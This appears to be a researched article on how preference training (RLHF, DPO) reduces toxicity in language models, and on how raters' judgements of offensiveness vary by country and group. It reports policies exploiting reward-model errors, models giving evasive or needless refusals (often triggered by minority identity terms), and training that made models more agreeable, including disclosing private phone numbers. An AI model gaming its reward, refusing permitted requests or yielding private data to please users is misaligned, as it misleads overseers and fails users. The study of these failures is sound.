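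A reward model only approximates its raters' judgments, and training against it reinforces whatever it scores highly, including replies it scores highly by mistake. Suppose it has learned to recognise insults mainly by their swear words and so scores polite contempt highly. If the policy happens to write a politely contemptuous reply, training will make such replies more likely, and the score will rise even though the replies get no better or get worse.

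Bai and colleagues give an example of such a mistake, though it concerns honesty rather than toxicity. They wrote two answers to a question about American presidential elections. The first admitted ignorance and suggested a web search, and the second gave a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors. Their reward model scored the second much higher. It had been trained only on replies written by language models, so text that a person wrote to be subtly misleading may have been unlike anything in its training data.

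To measure how much policies exploit the reward model during training, the researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and used the other as a check. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was benefiting from that model's particular errors. Larger reward models were harder to exploit.

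This check can miss errors that both reward models share, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if nobody in a rater pool recognises a slur against the Roma, reward models trained on either half of the comparisons will probably fail to penalise it. Their scores will agree, and training will not discourage the policy from using the word.

New comparisons can correct some of these errors. Bai and colleagues deployed improved policies roughly every week, had crowdworkers compare the policies' replies, and retrained the reward model on the results. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers clearly preferred a policy trained partly on the newer comparisons to one trained only on the original ones. The 22,000 comparisons collected from these policies gave the reward model more examples of excellent help, but they were all about helpfulness and included no new judgements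 about which replies were harmful.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict whenever a user asks for something harmful, because the most helpful reply then tends to be the most harmful one. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on one goal did much worse than chance when tested on the other. A model guessing at random would pick the right reply half the time, so a score below that means the model had learned to systematically favor the wrong reply.

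Training the reward model on both kinds of data largely solved this problem. The model could learn to favour helpful answers to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones. Larger reward models handled both kinds of comparison better and were less sensitive to the proportion of each in the training data.

The policy was harder to balance. Earlier in the project, many of Anthropic's policies gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed even slight displeasure. The researchers found that the policy's replies to harmful requests already scored near the top of the range in the comparison data, while its replies to ordinary requests had room to improve. A sentence such as "I can't answer that" is enough to score well on a harmful request, and a model can learn to say it much more easily than it can learn to be useful.

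The way Anthropic collected its data further encouraged evasive replies. Because each conversation continued from the more harmful reply, later comparisons were often between two bad replies, which taught the model what to avoid but little about how to respond instead. Bai and colleagues say that after the first turn, the data never included examples of what a sophisticated answer to a harmful request might look like.

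A tenant might want a letter asking his landlord to keep gypsies out of the flat upstairs. A model could write the letter, refuse, or explain why the request is discriminatory and offer to write about whatever is worrying him, such as noise. Bai and colleagues wanted the third response and called a model that gives it a "hostage negotiator". If the data contain hardly any such replies, the reward model has little basis for ranking them above a flat refusal, and the policy will tend to refuse.

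The researchers reduced the problem by including more ordinary requests in the policy's training. Having raters choose the better reply is a fuller solution, but some crowdworkers in early trials were confused by having to provoke the model into harmful behaviour while rewarding its least harmful reply.

### What changes inside the network

Lower probabilities for toxic replies could mean that a model has lost the ability to write them, or that it still can but does so less often. To find out which, Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, with DPO and compared its internal workings before and after.

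GPT-2 medium processes text in 24 layers. As a word passes through them, the model keeps a running list of 1,024 numbers that represents the word and its context. Each layer contains 4,096 units, called neurons, and each neuron can add a fixed pattern to the list. The amount depends on the neuron's activation, which depends on the list it receives. The final list determines which word is likely to come next, so a neuron whose pattern points towards swear words makes swearing more likely whenever it is active.

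To find such neurons, Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal numbers, which it did with 94% accuracy. They then selected the 128 neurons whose patterns were most similar to the direction the probe had found. Some of these neurons promoted obscenities, and others milder insults such as "delusional" and "hypocritical". Subtracting a single neuron's pattern from the final list reduced the average toxicity score on 1,199 especially provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, so at least some of these patterns contributed to toxic output.

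For the DPO training, the researchers created 24,576 pairs of continuations to sentences from Wikipedia. GPT-2 wrote the preferred continuation normally. For the rejected one, the researchers used the probe to steer GPT-2 towards toxic text. No human rater compared the results, so the experiment tests the training method and reveals little about anyone's preferences. The researchers also used the same probe to find the toxic neurons, which may have made changes in those neurons especially easy to see.

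DPO reduced the toxicity score to 0.208. Given the words "You are such a piece of", the original model continued with an obscenity, while the trained one wrote "work" and went on to praise the person. Training had hardly changed the network's weights, the numbers that it adjusts, and the toxic neurons' patterns were almost unchanged. Many tiny changes across the layers together shifted the running list so that it activated the toxic neurons less.

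Lee and colleagues concluded that the model had kept its capacity for toxic text but learned to bypass it. To test this, they made seven of the toxic neurons ten times as sensitive to their usual triggers. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level, and the model's general command of language was no worse. This is strong evidence that the capacity was still there, at least in this model.

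Later work confirmed that conclusion but corrected the explanation. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024, revised 2025), Yang, Sondej and colleagues applied DPO to GPT-2 medium and three larger models with up to 8 billion parameters, using the same machine-generated pairs. They then set only the toxic neurons in each original model to their post-DPO activation levels. If lower activation in these neurons explained the drop in toxicity, this change should have reproduced most of it. Adjusting the 256 neurons closest to the toxic direction reproduced 24% of the drop in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral and about 3% or less in Llama and Gemma.

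The rest came from small shifts across the whole network. Slightly more than half of the neurons contributed less to toxicity after DPO, and their reductions outweighed the increases in the others. Some of the improvement came from neurons that push the output away from toxic words and had become more active. When Yang and colleagues copied the post-DPO activation levels of all the neurons whose contribution had fallen, toxicity fell more than it had with DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and almost as much in Llama and Gemma.

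Yang and colleagues could also imitate DPO without training. Changing the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction reduced toxicity, matched DPO's toxicity score in Llama and gave a lower score in the other three models. The edited models were somewhat worse at reproducing Wikipedia sentences. Yang and colleagues infer that the harmful capabilities remain, thinly masked, and that a disturbance almost anywhere in the network might expose them.

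Both teams suspect that the pressure to stay close to the reference model explains why the changes are so small and widely spread. This is plausible, since leaving most of a network's internal workings alone helps preserve its old behaviour, but neither team tested it by training without that pressure. The KL penalty applies to output probabilities, and a network could in principle keep those nearly constant while changing a great deal internally.

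Some researchers have tried to remove the model's capacity to produce toxic text. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, note that probes can still detect toxic directions inside models after DPO. Their method trains a small classifier to tell from the model's internal numbers whether it is processing a toxic or a harmless continuation. At the same time, it trains the language model to make the two indistinguishable, while keeping its predictions on harmless text close to the original. On the smallest version of GPT-2, the method's toxicity score after prompts from the training collection was 0.096, compared with 0.151 for DPO.

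If erasure leaves a model unable to distinguish internally between an insult and a harmless phrase, the model might struggle to moderate a forum or explain why a remark upset someone. The study by Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues was not designed to detect this problem, since it measured general ability on Wikipedia text, which rarely calls for such judgements.

It is also unclear how far findings about one network apply to another. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (Beniwal and Singh, 2026) looked for the layers most associated with toxicity in five models with between 1 and 3 billion parameters. With one method, those layers were near the beginning of TinyLlama and near the end of Llama 3.2. Editing the selected neuron layers reduced the share of unsafe outputs in both models by about six percentage points, but editing the layers that combine information from different words increased it by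 about four. The study did not compare models before and after preference training, so its results neither support nor contradict the account of DPO. They do suggest that the location of toxicity in GPT-2 would be a poor guide to its location in other models. None of these studies examined a model as large as the leading chatbots or compared a model before and after training on human judgements of offensive text.

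## How much toxicity the training removes, and what it costs

In OpenAI's tests, InstructGPT's toxicity depended on its instructions. Ouyang and colleagues report that it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful. Without that instruction it was no less toxic than GPT-3, and when asked for toxic text it was much more toxic.

### InstructGPT followed instructions, good or bad

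The researchers drew 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, spread roughly evenly from harmless to very toxic, and averaged the Perspective scores of the models' continuations. Such a sample contains far more toxic prompts than usual, which inflates every average, so only the differences between models are informative. The largest version of each model had these scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Instruction | GPT-3 | GPT-3 trained on sample answers only | InstructGPT |
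|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Produce toxic text | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

Asking for respectful text made no difference to GPT-3's toxicity score but lowered InstructGPT's by 16%. Asking for toxic text raised InstructGPT's score by 71% and GPT-3's by only 23%, and InstructGPT then wrote very toxic continuations even of mild prompts. Training had mainly made the model better at following instructions, as one would expect given that OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first.

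Human raters confirmed the first two results on 1,729 prompts. They also found every model somewhat less toxic than they would have expected from the prompts. They rated the model trained only on sample answers the least toxic, but its continuations fitted the prompts worst and the raters liked them least. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it often wrote very short or garbled text.

OpenAI also tested for stereotyping, using pairs of sentences that differ in the group or gender they mention. A model with no bias should assign both sentences the same probability. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on this test, and the instruction to be respectful made its score worse. The instruction widened the gap between the two probabilities, but the model didn't consistently favor the stereotyped sentence, so it is hard to say what the change would mean for a user.

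### Preferences in general and toxicity in particular

InstructGPT's training data contained few sensitive requests. Anthropic's dataset has many comparisons about harm, so training on it might reduce toxicity more. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) tested this on four open models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters: three sizes of Pythia, a family built for research, and Meta's Llama. They used about 100,000 of Anthropic's comparisons, covering helpfulness and harmlessness. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred replies, then trained one copy with PPO and another with DPO.

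Each model generated five continuations of each of about 1,200 prompts known to provoke toxic text. Its toxicity was the highest Perspective score among the five continuations, averaged across prompts. Toxicity rose slightly after the imitation stage and fell slightly after PPO or DPO. The net change was negligible and probably within the margin of error. There was also almost no change when the test used non-toxic prompts, or when it included an instruction to be rude.

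They found a likely reason in the data, where Perspective rated 5.7% of the preferred replies toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Imitating the preferred replies therefore taught the models to produce some toxic text, which the later training on comparisons had to undo. The small gap between the two rates also means that most comparisons contained little information about toxicity.

Training had larger effects on other behaviour. The models' rate of agreement with 1,152 stereotyped statements about 24 demographic groups rose from under 40% to over 80%. Their accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell by a quarter. They got better at recognising wrongdoing, and the share of immoral actions they failed to condemn fell from 57% to about 39%.

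The results on stereotypes and wrongdoing may have a common cause. Both were yes-or-no tests. "Yes" was always the prejudiced answer to the stereotypes, and it was always the correct answer about the actions, because the researchers had included only immoral ones. A model that had only become more likely to say yes would therefore seem both more prejudiced and better at recognizing wrongdoing. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju suggest that the helpfulness data made the models more likely to agree with users, which would also fit the results of their privacy test. In that test, which the 2024 preprint of *More RLHF, More Trust?* describes more fully, a user gave the model somebody's phone number, said it was private and then asked for it. Training increased such disclosures by about 12%.

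The study is good evidence that training on a general preference dataset can leave toxicity unchanged, but weaker evidence about large commercial models. The researchers expect similar trends in those models because earlier work found that larger models are not inherently more trustworthy. But Bai and colleagues had found that larger reward models were better at learning helpfulness and harmlessness together, and difficulty learning both seems to be why training failed here.

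### From English to other languages

Training on comparisons that are only about toxicity has a much larger effect, and the effect extends beyond the language of the comparisons. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, took the machine-generated English pairs that Lee and colleagues had used on GPT-2 and applied DPO to six multilingual models. They then tested the models in 17 languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Russian, on about 1,000 prompts meant to elicit toxic text. They generated 25 continuations of each prompt. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, averaged over the languages, fell in every model:

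| Model (billions of parameters) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3) | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM (1.7) | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM (7.1) | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 (7) | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 (8) | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 (8) | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The four larger models improved less, probably because the researchers adjusted under 2% of the models' parameters to save computing power. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. The researchers suspect that mGPT was trained on less text in these languages and so represents them less like English. To test this, they measured how well a model could match a sentence to its translation, and found that better matching between two languages correlated with a larger drop in toxicity.

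They attribute the transfer to neurons that promote toxic words in several languages. Toxic prompts in different languages activated the same neurons, and training in English reduced that activation. Yang and colleagues found that such neurons account for only a small part of DPO's effect in English, so the neurons may be only part of the explanation here too.

Earlier researchers had trained models in English to refuse malicious requests and found much weaker transfer to other languages, even to Chinese, which has plenty of text available. Reductions in toxicity may transfer more easily because a swear word is toxic in almost any sentence, while whether a request is malicious depends on what the user is asking for.

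Some prompts were translations from English, and people wrote others to draw out toxic text specific to a culture. The averages combine both kinds, so they do not show whether English training reduced insults that have no English counterpart. The researchers also scored all the continuations with Perspective, which could miss an insult in Hindi that it would detect in English. It would then also miss any reduction in such insults, which could be another reason Hindi appeared to improve so little.

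### Ability and variety

The trained models also wrote slightly worse. Li, Yong and Bach used a separate language model to measure perplexity, or how surprising a text is to that model. Higher perplexity usually means less fluent text. It rose for all six trained models, and for mGPT it went from 18.7 to 23.7. A higher learning rate removed more toxicity but made the text less fluent. The text also became less varied, mostly in the larger models. Distinct words made up 51% of the words in Aya-23's continuations before training and 43% afterwards. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju also found that their models' outputs became more predictable at the imitation stage, and usually even more so after PPO or DPO.

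Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found a larger loss of ability when they trained GPT-3 on preferences of every kind. The largest model's score fell from 64 to 44 on one reading comprehension test and from 39 to 24 on translation from French. They recovered most of this loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, which raised the scores to 60 and 34. Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well. In a smaller model, the losses remained even when the penalty's weight was a hundred times the default.

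Narrower training seems to do less damage. When Li, Yong and Bach gave the larger BLOOM model multiple-choice tests in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese, its scores after detoxification were almost the same as before, and often slightly higher. Unlike a loss of fluency or general ability, which affects all of a model's users more or less equally, needless refusals affect some people more than others.

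### Needless refusals

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) reports that other developers and researchers had used Anthropic's dataset to train more than 200 models. Chehbouni and colleagues, at McGill University and the Mila institute in Montreal, read a random tenth of the replies marked as the better of each pair in Anthropic's harmlessness data, about 4,200 replies, to find out how many were good and how many were only less bad than the alternative.

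Only 11.8% of the responses were judged acceptable, meaning that the model declined for a good reason or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed, by producing nonsense, repeating the question or saying it did not understand. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, for example because they answered a request for criminal advice or expressed a hateful opinion.

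That last figure is not directly comparable with the Harvard finding that 5.7% of preferred replies were toxic, because the Harvard researchers included the much larger helpfulness data and counted only toxic wording. By their measure, a politely worded guide to burglary would not be toxic. The Montreal figures rest on a single reading of each conversation by the researchers themselves, who acknowledge that several readers would have been better. Even allowing generously for error, the data contain few examples of a good reply to a bad request, which fits Bai and colleagues' own explanation of why their early models were so evasive.

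Chehbouni and colleagues then used DPO to train three older models on the dataset: GPT-2 large, Pythia and Meta's OPT. They chose these because none had had much safety training. They tested the models with XSTest, a collection of unsafe prompts and of safe ones that a badly trained model might refuse because of a keyword or topic. GPT-2 refused almost nothing after training on the helpfulness data alone. After training on the full dataset, it refused 61% of the unsafe prompts and 34% of the safe ones. OPT refused 63% and 26%, and Pythia 44% and 16%.

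The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also picks up replies from a confused model. GPT-2 had learned to apologise for not understanding, and the word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its outputs. Some of these "refusals" therefore copied failures in the training data, though the result is much the same for the person asking.

The refusals also depended on whom a prompt mentioned. The researchers took 50 prompts about discrimination and put 50 identity terms into each. GPT-2 refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but 30% of those that used the term "young" and 20% of those that used "older".

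Chehbouni and colleagues trace this to the way Anthropic collected the conversations. Crowdworkers who were trying to provoke the model often brought up minorities, so words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmlessness data, while "old" and "young" are more common in the helpfulness data. A model can learn from this that mentioning a minority is itself a sign of danger.

To test the explanation, the researchers removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of the 50 terms and trained the models again. The models then refused safe prompts less often for almost all of the groups. On XSTest, GPT-2's refusals of safe prompts fell from 34% to 23%, but its refusals of unsafe ones also fell, from 61% to 49%, so part of its improvement may have come from learning to refuse less in general. Pythia's refusals of safe prompts hardly changed. Even so, the differences between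 groups are hard to explain without the identity terms.

Leading developers now report far lower rates of needless refusal. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, a safety report published with the model, gives 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.1. The rate can rise from one release to the next. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, reports 0.23% for Opus 4.5, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, and most of these refusals concerned chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reports one of the lowest rates of any recent model. OpenAI claims in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones.

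Companies ran these tests on their own models with their own prompts, so the rates are not comparable with those from XSTest. They still make it unlikely that training on human feedback has to produce refusals at anything like GPT-2's rate. But a model could have an overall refusal rate of 0.1% and still refuse every prompt about one small group, if those prompts made up one in a thousand of the test.

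### Text by and about minorities

Researchers noticed a related problem before RLHF became common. In 2021, Xu and colleagues found that efforts to make language models less toxic can make them worse at modelling text from under-represented groups. Ouyang and colleagues cite this finding and attribute it to prejudicial correlations in the training data. Also in 2021, Welbl and colleagues reported a similar loss for text both about and by minorities.

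Much online writing that mentions gay people is abusive, so a classifier trained on it may learn to treat the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity, as Perspective once did. When developers use that classifier to train a language model to avoid toxic text, the model also becomes less likely to produce ordinary sentences about gay people's lives. A gay man who asks it for help with his wedding speech gets a worse draft, even though nobody intended to exclude him.

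The Montreal study is more recent evidence of the same kind of mistake, but in human comparisons instead of a classifier's labels. The researchers varied the group named in a prompt but did not vary the prompt's dialect, so the study does not repeat the earlier tests.

Dialect can also affect what a model assumes about a speaker. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models were prejudiced against speakers of African American English, for instance matching them with less prestigious jobs, and that the prejudice persisted after training on human feedback. A toxicity test would not detect this, because a sentence like "She would make a good cleaner" contains no insult. Detecting it requires comparing the jobs the model recommends when people say the same things in African American English and in standard English.

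An average toxicity score can also stay level while one group's treatment gets worse, if another group's improves. Zalouk and Chen, in *Measuring and Reducing Bias in LLMs*, studied models trained on votes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites used mostly by programmers, many of them white men. After training, completions became less toxic for sentences with male pronouns and more toxic for those with female pronouns, and the difference was greater in larger models. This is weak evidence, since the models were small by current standards and the votes were about the quality of technical answers, but it is still a reason to report results by group.

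### What developers measure now

Current system cards rarely contain anything like the InstructGPT table. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mainly reports a "safe completion" rate, the share of replies and actions that OpenAI's safety policies allow. Toxic language counts against the model only if it breaks one of those policies. Hate is a category in the tests that combine text with images, where Astra scored slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI says the difference is not statistically significant.

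OpenAI built its main tests around conversations that its existing models did not yet handle well, because models had come close to perfect scores on the older tests. This is a sensible way to find remaining faults, but OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The card's results therefore show that Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor on difficult cases, but not how often it insults people in ordinary use.

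Anthropic similarly measures how often a model responds harmlessly to requests that break its rules. The rate rose from 97.27% for Claude Opus 4 to 98.76% for Opus 4.1 and 99.78% for Opus 4.5, which leaves little room to compare later models. One of Anthropic's system cards has separate headings for forbidden requests, harmless requests, ambiguous requests, child safety, political bias and social bias, but none for toxicity.

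Testing chatbots with requests rather than text to continue makes sense because modern chatbots seldom continue half-sentences, and someone who asks for a racist leaflet poses a clearer problem than someone who enters half a sentence from Reddit. Tests based on requests also catch polite text that does harm, but they reveal less about insults that nobody asked for, such as a condescending remark in an otherwise useful answer. The switch also makes progress since 2022 hard to quantify. The evidence suggests that leading models now refuse nearly all plainly abusive requests in their developers' tests, which InstructGPT did not, but no continuous series of toxicity scores connects the two.

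### Whose judgement a low score reflects

Automatic toxicity scores are circular because they rely on the judgments of the people who labelled the training data, and better tests of the same kind would have the same problem. Perspective learned from comments that people had labelled, so a lower Perspective score after training means that the model writes less of what those people would have called toxic. If they failed to recognise an insult, Perspective will probably miss it too.

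Suppose a model writes 1,000 replies. Sixty contain insults that almost everyone recognises, and twenty contain slurs that only the people they target recognise. Training removes fifty of the insults and none of the slurs. The automatic scorer misses the slurs, so it counts sixty toxic replies before training and ten afterwards, a reduction of 83%. A reader from the targeted group recognises both, so she counts eighty before and thirty afterwards, a reduction of about 63%. Twenty of the thirty that remain contain slurs against her own group.

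False positives also distort the measured drop in toxicity. Perspective over-flagged African-American English as toxic, so a model could improve its score just by no longer writing in that dialect.

The scores still have some value because different people labelled Perspective's comments and compared InstructGPT's replies. Training on the second group's choices could therefore fail to satisfy the first group, and it did fail without the instruction to be respectful. The experiment across languages is more circular, because tools trained on labelled comments both shaped the toxic half of each training pair and scored the results, and no person judged the outputs.

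Adding human raters helps only if they know something the automated scorer missed. OpenAI checked results on 1,729 prompts with its own raters, most of whom it had screened for agreement with its researchers. Their ratings supported the Perspective results, which is good evidence that the tool made no gross errors on those texts, but weak evidence about how it handles a slur unknown to both these raters and the people who labeled Perspective's training data.

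OpenAI's safe completion rate uses a written policy instead of the raters' judgement, but it has the same problem. OpenAI trains its models to follow its policies, then uses those policies to decide which replies are safe. If the policies don't cover the landlord letter that calls Roma "gypsies", a model can write the letter and still get a perfect score.

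## How judgements of offensiveness differ between cultures and groups

The choice of raters matters more when people would judge the same output differently. In one old joke, a castaway shows his rescuers the two synagogues he has built on his island, one where he prays and one he would never set foot in. Many Jews tell this joke about themselves with affection. A reader who doesn't know who is telling it might take it as a jibe at Jews as quarrelsome, and a reader who knows nothing about synagogues might not see a joke at all. Raters usually see only the text, so their answers depend partly on what they already know and care about.

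Researchers have asked thousands of people to judge what is offensive. The answers vary by country and group, but individuals within a country differ from each other far more than countries do.

### Ratings from 21 countries

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of ratings by 4,309 people in 21 countries, including Egypt, Nigeria, India, Vietnam, Japan, Brazil, Germany and the United States. The researchers, most of them at Google, grouped the countries into eight regions and recruited at least 500 people in each through an online survey panel. All participants said they read and wrote English well.

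Each person rated 35 English comments from Jigsaw's public datasets on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Half of the participants saw extremely offensive language defined as profane, vulgar or very rude wording meant to insult a person or group. The other half used their own idea of offensiveness. Every comment received ratings from at least three people in each region.

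*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), a companion study of the same ratings, found significant differences between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. If the scale runs from 0 to 4, the average rating was 1.19 in the Arab region, 1.13 in Latin America, and 0.80 in both Oceania and the "Sinosphere" (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam). The gap between the highest and lowest averages is about what would result if four in ten raters chose one step higher on the scale. It is small compared with the spread of ratings within each of these regions, where the standard deviation was between 1.2 and 1.5.

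The differences remained when the researchers accounted for participants' age, gender or socioeconomic status, each in a separate analysis. Giving participants a definition narrowed the regional differences but did not remove them. Clearer instructions may therefore not be enough for developers to get a single standard, although this definition was only one sentence long and a detailed rulebook might do better.

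Countries in the same region could also differ. Average ratings were above 1.2 in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina, and below 0.6 in China. The researchers suspect that China's low figure partly reflects an unusual group of participants, two thirds of whom were between 30 and 50 years old. The regional differences persisted when they left China out.

Language may explain some of the variation. Participants could answer that they did not understand a comment, and those in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa. Canadians seem unlikely to have understood less English than Vietnamese participants, so they may have been more willing to admit that they had missed a reference, while others guessed. The researchers excluded these answers from their main analysis but could not exclude guesses. English speakers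 who take online surveys in Cairo or Hanoi may also differ from most people who live there.

### Care, purity and the limits of geography

After rating the comments, participants completed a questionnaire about six moral concerns: care for others, equality, reward according to merit, authority, loyalty and purity (avoiding physical or spiritual contamination). In the companion study, Davani and colleagues found that care and purity helped explain the regional differences. One person might object to the castaway joke because it could hurt Jewish readers, and another because it makes fun of a place of worship.

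People whose concern for care was one point above their country's average, on a five-point scale, rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For concern about purity, the difference was 0.05 points. A country's average score on either concern had no significant effect once the researchers had accounted for individual scores.

This evidence is correlational, and some of it may simply reflect that some people tend to choose high numbers on any scale, which would raise both their moral scores and their offensiveness ratings. The participants who agreed most strongly with all six sets of moral statements came mainly from the Indian, Arab and sub-Saharan African regions, so this habit could be mistaken for a cultural difference in values.

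The companion study also estimated that differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, differences between countries for 2.9% and differences between regions for 0.7%. Much of the rest presumably came from differences between the comments themselves.

Davani and colleagues reported similar results in the D3CODE paper, which measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Raters' agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 with people from their own region and from 0.09 to 0.11 with people from other regions. Replacing American raters with Egyptian ones would therefore probably make the average judgement somewhat stricter, but two Egyptian raters would still often disagree.

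Small average differences can still change the label on a particular comment. One comment asked whether growing American support for adultery, abortion, same-sex marriage and even theft changes God's law. Most raters in the Arab, Indian, Latin American and North American regions found it offensive, while most in Western Europe, Oceania, the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa did not. There is no obvious split between religious and secular societies. Each region had only about four raters per comment, so one or two people could reverse its verdict. The example therefore shows how a label can depend on the rater pool, but it is weak evidence of what Nigerians or Germans think. Regions disagreed more about comments that mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation than about other comments.

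The ratings also help identify whose standard an automatic scorer reflects. In the companion study, scores from Perspective matched majority opinion best in Latin America and the Arab region, and worst in Oceania and the Sinosphere. Davani and colleagues suggest that this pattern arises because companies recruit many of their raters in poorer countries. Perspective's scores also agreed more with the ratings of people who scored high on care. These results suggest that Perspective, though an American product, does not simply apply an American standard.

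Language models used as raters may have different biases. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (*The Ghost Annotator*, 2026) had four open models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters label comments from this dataset and three others. All four models' labels differed systematically from those of raters in sub-Saharan Africa. When a model chose a label that no human rater had chosen, the larger models tended to be more confident than the smaller ones. Lai and colleagues suspect that the text used in pretraining favours majority cultures. If so, a company that replaces its human raters with a language model might lose some of the diversity those raters provided, and would not be able to detect the loss from the model's confidence.

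### When outsiders see more harm than insiders

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compared the judgements of ingroup raters, who belonged to the group a post was about, with those of outgroup raters, who did not. National comparisons cannot show whether these two sets of raters differ. The posts were about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women.

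The researchers took 2,520 posts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements that a language model wrote about minorities. They recruited 828 people in the United States and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how toxic, offensive or harmful each post was to the group concerned. Three ingroup and three outgroup raters judged each post, and scores above 3 counted as toxic.

The two sets of raters disagreed about 27.5% of the posts. Suvarna and colleagues call a disagreement "missed harm" when ingroup raters find a post toxic and outgroup raters do not, and "amplified harm" when the reverse is true. The castaway joke would be a case of amplified harm if Jewish raters enjoyed it and other raters condemned it on their behalf. It would be missed harm if Jewish raters recognised an old prejudice in it and the others just laughed.

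Overall, outgroup raters more often saw harm that ingroup raters did not (amplified harm) than missed harm that ingroup raters saw. Outgroup raters gave higher toxicity scores than ingroup raters to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, and amplified harm was also common for posts about Jews. For posts about Asian people, outgroup raters gave lower scores and more often missed harm that Asian raters saw. The two kinds of disagreement were closer to balanced for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people. Outgroup raters may still have judged these posts poorly, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

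Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans have become especially sensitive about some groups, which leads people outside those groups to overestimate harm. The wording of the question may also have contributed, because raters were asked how toxic a post was to a particular community. Ingroup raters could rely on their own reactions, but outgroup raters had to guess at other people's, and considerate raters who were unsure might well have guessed high.

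These results suggest that listening to the people targeted by a text does not always produce a stricter standard. Suvarna and colleagues argue that ingroup judgements should be the reference for detecting toxicity. In their data, this would generally make the standard more permissive for posts about women and stricter for posts about Asian people.

The pattern changed when raters saw the posts in context. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, write a hostile and a harmless online conversation around each post, kept the realistic ones, and asked raters to judge the posts again. Disagreement fell for posts about Asian and Black people but rose for the other six groups, mainly because outgroup raters missed more harm. The castaway joke would read very differently in a thread accusing Jews of causing trouble wherever they live than in a rabbi's speech, and outsiders may be slower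 to recognise what the thread implies.

The choice of raters mattered less when the researchers trained toxicity classifiers. They tested versions of an open Llama model on 669 posts, using ingroup judgements as the correct answers. The model trained on ingroup labels was right 75.2% of the time, compared with 72.3% for the one trained on outgroup labels and 74.9% for the one trained on the majority vote of both groups. The ingroup model beat the majority-vote model by only about two posts, on a test that favoured it by treating ingroup judgements as correct. This is weak evidence for relying on ingroup labels alone. On the same test, Llama without this training scored 64.3% and Perspective 58.6%, so training on either group's judgements helped considerably.

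The ingroup raters were also not typical of their groups. About 97% of the Black raters and 93% of the women were Christian, and 90% of the Jewish raters were men. Jewish women might judge a joke about Jewish mothers differently, but the sample included too few of them to show much about that. It is uncertain how well results from machine-written posts and American raters apply to what people say elsewhere.

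### When raters do not recognise a dialect

Outsiders can also misjudge a dialect. African American English has its own grammar and vocabulary, and some words that other Americans find rude are ordinary or friendly among its speakers. Perspective over-flagged the dialect, and in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues found the same tendency in classifiers trained on widely used datasets of tweets.

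Sap and colleagues also tested whether knowing a tweet's likely dialect would change raters' judgements. They told some raters that a tweet was probably in African American English and showed others only the tweet. Those told the dialect were less likely to call the tweet offensive. Since the words were identical, the most natural explanation is that some raters had mistaken an unfamiliar dialect for rudeness. Some may instead have become more lenient because they did not want to appear prejudiced. The experiment shows that the label depends on what the rater knows, but it cannot by itself establish which label is right.

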